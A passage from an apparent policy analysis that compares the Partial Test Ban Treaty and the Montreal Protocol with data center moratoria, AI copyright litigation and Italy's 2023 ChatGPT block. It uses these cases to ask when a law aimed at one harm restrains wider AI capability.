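Fear of radioactive fallout led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did much less to restrain nuclear weapons. The United Nations recounts that in March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, contaminated Marshall Islanders, US servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists in Missouri then studied some 300,000 baby teeth for radioactive strontium, and their findings added to public pressure, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed*.

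The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests, but the talks failed in 1962–63 because the two sides couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*). The Americans feared that without inspections they would miss small underground explosions. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, then dropped the demand that a treaty cover underground tests (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry). In August 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal if no radioactive debris left the country.

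The table shows how many tests the three countries conducted before and after they signed. The totals come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The split at 1963 is approximate for underground tests.

| Tests by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain | July 1945 to August 1963 | August 1963 to September 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Above ground or under water | 457 | 0 |
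| Underground | About 118 | About 1,217 |
| All tests, per year | 32 | 37 |

The earlier period includes a voluntary pause in testing from November 1958 to September 1961. Excluding the pause raises the earlier rate to about 38 tests a year, so the three countries tested almost exactly as often after the treaty as before it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986.

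The treaty did reduce fallout. France and China refused to sign and together carried out about 70 more atmospheric tests, far fewer than the signatories had been conducting. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes that some underground tests also leaked radioactive material.

Underground testing wasn't a perfect substitute for testing in the air. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons in the air in 1961, while the largest underground test ever, an American one in 1971, was about 5 megatons. So the treaty probably did end tests of the largest bombs, but this mattered little to the arms race because both sides were turning to smaller warheads on more accurate missiles.

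Defenders of the 1963 treaty point to the agreements that followed it, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, limits on missile defences in 1972, a cap on the size of underground tests in 1974 and a comprehensive test ban in 1996. The 1963 treaty committed its signatories to keep seeking an end to all tests, and it showed that the two superpowers could reach an agreement on nuclear weapons less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that 116 countries signed, including several that might have built bombs, such as Brazil, India and South Africa.

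But the crisis had frightened both governments into talking, and it might have led to later agreements even without this treaty. Moving the explosions underground also removed the harm that ordinary people could see and measure in their children's teeth. The complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate and still isn't in force. The treaty probably made later diplomacy easier but weakened public demand for it, and critics of narrow AI laws fear a similar loss of demand.

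### Limits on data centers

Computing power is a closer parallel to CFCs than chatbots or deepfakes are, because it is an input that every advanced model needs rather than a product feature. In 2026, American states and towns began to restrict the data centers that supply it because of concerns about electricity bills, water, noise and air quality.

New York was the first state to pause new data centers. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause of up to a year on those that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Oregon has frozen air and water permits for data centers until July 2027. By October, more than 300 local governments had adopted their own pauses.

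The restrictions are less severe than these numbers suggest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, checked projects one by one and found that local pauses were likely to delay three of them. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that these three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. Most of the pauses did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or would expire before the developer needed approval. The United States expects to add 38 gigawatts in 2027, a pace at which 2.3 gigawatts takes about 22 days to build.

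That count left out Texas, the largest market. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting for grid connections in August and widened the pause to environmental permits on September 21 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Two advocacy groups then found that Texas regulators had taken 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). Abbott lost the November election. By November 17 the state had resumed environmental permits, so that part of the pause lasted eight weeks (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

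The next pause may last longer. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for Texans, and complains that data centers are using up the state's water and electricity (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Thomas (2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Together they have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data center capacity.

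Much of that capacity has only been proposed. According to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), SemiAnalysis expected that about 311 of the more than 410 gigawatts of grid requests in Texas would never become real projects. Thomas also stresses that the governors promised pauses and new rules, not bans, and that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide are less exposed.

SemiAnalysis' pre-election assessment, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), is a better guide to the possible effect. SemiAnalysis considers most of the 2027 construction secure, but work had not started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts expected in 2028. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of that 2028 total. If a new Texas pause pushed half of the state's 2028 capacity into 2029, the country would add about 9 gigawatts less in 2028, or 15% less than planned. The shortfall would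 be about 8% of the capacity expected from 2026 to 2028.

That would reduce an input to general capability by much more than the chatbot or deepfake laws could. Frontier research might still slow by less than 8%, because a developer short of chips can keep its training runs going by taking chips from the services it provides to customers.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Huxiu reports that the largest operators were already choosing places with friendly policies, and that SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for their 2026 capacity by only 1% in six months. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that investment in data centers moves elsewhere when a community rejects one, though Iceotope sells cooling equipment and has an interest in saying so. But moving can be slow and expensive. One Oracle project in New Mexico slipped from 2026 to 2029 after problems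 with permits.

Moving also gets harder as more places adopt limits. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley expects Washington to keep supporting construction and thinks the real constraint is the growing number of local decisions that federal policy can't reach. Even so, a company can build abroad, in a country whose government wants the investment.

A developer that can't get power from the grid can generate its own. SemiAnalysis counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power equipment for AI. But a gas plant needs an air permit, so the Texas freeze on environmental permits worried SemiAnalysis more than the earlier grid audit did. The freeze closed off the main way around the state's own grid restriction, though only for eight weeks.

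### Copyright and training data

Copyright owners have gone to court to restrict training data, another input that every language model needs. They want payment and control over their work, and few are trying to prevent autonomous hacking. But if a court had ruled that developers need permission for every book and web page, the ruling would have directly affected models' general capabilities.

The most expensive case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He ruled that scanning the books the company had bought was also fair use, but that keeping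 a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to withdraw or retrain a model.

The ruling and the settlement give developers a reason to obtain books legally. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, which is a guess, 480,000 of them cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid over the pirated copies. A company that follows this incentive will buy the books and train on the same words. The payment was large for Anthropic in 2025, but investors had just supplied $13 billion, and at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company would take in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

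Other judges have been less favourable to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the writers suing Meta had made the wrong arguments. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. If higher courts agreed, developers would have to license a great deal of text or do without it. They could still use older books, public documents and text written by other models, and the largest companies could afford licences that a startup could not.

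Developers can also train models in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because the training had taken place abroad. Japan has allowed most copying for machine analysis since 2019. A strict ruling in one country would give developers a reason to train elsewhere, unless it also stopped them from selling the finished model in the country that made the ruling.

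Developers disclose little about their data, so we can't observe exactly how training changed. The legal pressure has changed where developers get some of their books and encouraged licensing deals with publishers. There is much less evidence that it has reduced capabilities. The time horizons that METR measures have risen steeply since March 2025, a period that includes the ruling and the settlement. Recent gains also owe a lot to practice on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require copyrighted books.

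### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. Although the complaint was about training, the block only stopped people in Italy from using the product. OpenAI could still train its models in the United States. The authority let the service return in late April, after OpenAI made changes such as clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

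In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the effects of Italy's sudden block of the chatbot. They followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. On an average day, about 2.4% of users published a release, or finished version of a program. In the first two business days of the block, the Italians' chance of doing so fell by about half compared with the others, then recovered. Broader measures of activity didn't change significantly.

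*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this paper a year later, with quite different results. It covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and separates users by experience. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced users showed no overall change, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. One explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners spent hours trying to repair.

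*Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity fell 8.7% during the first week. The three estimates use different samples and definitions of output, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they differ on whether the block helped or hurt. None is evidence of a large and lasting effect. All three also concern the chatbot of 2023, and a block on today's coding agents would probably be far more disruptive.

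Italians had easy ways around the block. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found more Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and more use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. In their second paper, they call the evidence of circumvention tentative. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and many people didn't need one because Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available.

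### Three conditions for a real spillover

The cases suggest that a law against one harm will restrain a wider danger under three conditions:

- The law restricts something that the dangerous activity also needs.
- No close substitute would let the dangerous activity continue.
- The restriction holds everywhere the activity could move.

| Case | Does the wider danger need it? | Substitute | Where the activity could move | Wider effect |
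|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, the same gases cause both harms | HFCs, for a minority of uses | Almost nowhere | 9.7–12.5 billion tonnes a year avoided by 2010 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Only in part, since weapons can be tested in other ways | Underground tests | France and China stayed out | Signatories tested about as often as before |
| Data center limits | Yes, computing power | On-site power and cleaner designs | Other states and countries | About 2.3 gigawatts delayed, not counting Texas |
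| Copyright | Text, but not pirated text | Bought or licensed books | Countries with looser rules | No visible loss of capability |
| Italy's block | No, training didn't depend on Italian users | Other chatbots | Any foreign connection, through a VPN | Brief and mixed effects on programmers |

A law needs to do fairly well on all three, because each weakness further reduces how much the law stops. Suppose the nine states in Thomas' count stopped all their planned data centers, which make up 41% of the national pipeline. If developers moved half of that capacity to other states, about 20% of the pipeline would remain stopped. If they then changed the designs and got half of the remainder approved, about 10% would.

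The Montreal Protocol fits the second condition badly because CFCs had a close substitute, HFCs, and some companies switched to them. The treaty still helped the climate because most companies chose alternatives that harmed neither the ozone layer nor the climate, and because even the common HFC in refrigerators traps less heat than the CFC it replaced. So whether a substitute exists matters less than whether it carries the wider danger. In AI it usually does, since a developer that buys the books it trains on or filters its images ends up with a model that is just as good at hacking.

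The test ban fits the three conditions as far as testing is concerned. The conditions cover only a law's direct effects, so they don't account for the ban's influence on later treaties. A law could fail all three and still change politics, for better or worse.

Data centers are the hardest case to classify. Most of the laws on them are about water, noise and electricity bills, and a developer can address each of these. A quiet data center with its own power supply and little need for water would satisfy many of the neighbours and could train the same models. Barkin and colleagues are much less worried about candidates who want conditions on construction than about those who want a pause, because a developer can pay for grid upgrades or change the cooling system and then build. At first sight, data centers meet the first two conditions, because nobody can train a frontier model without a great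 deal of computing power. If they failed only the third, pauses in enough states and countries would restrain AI in general.
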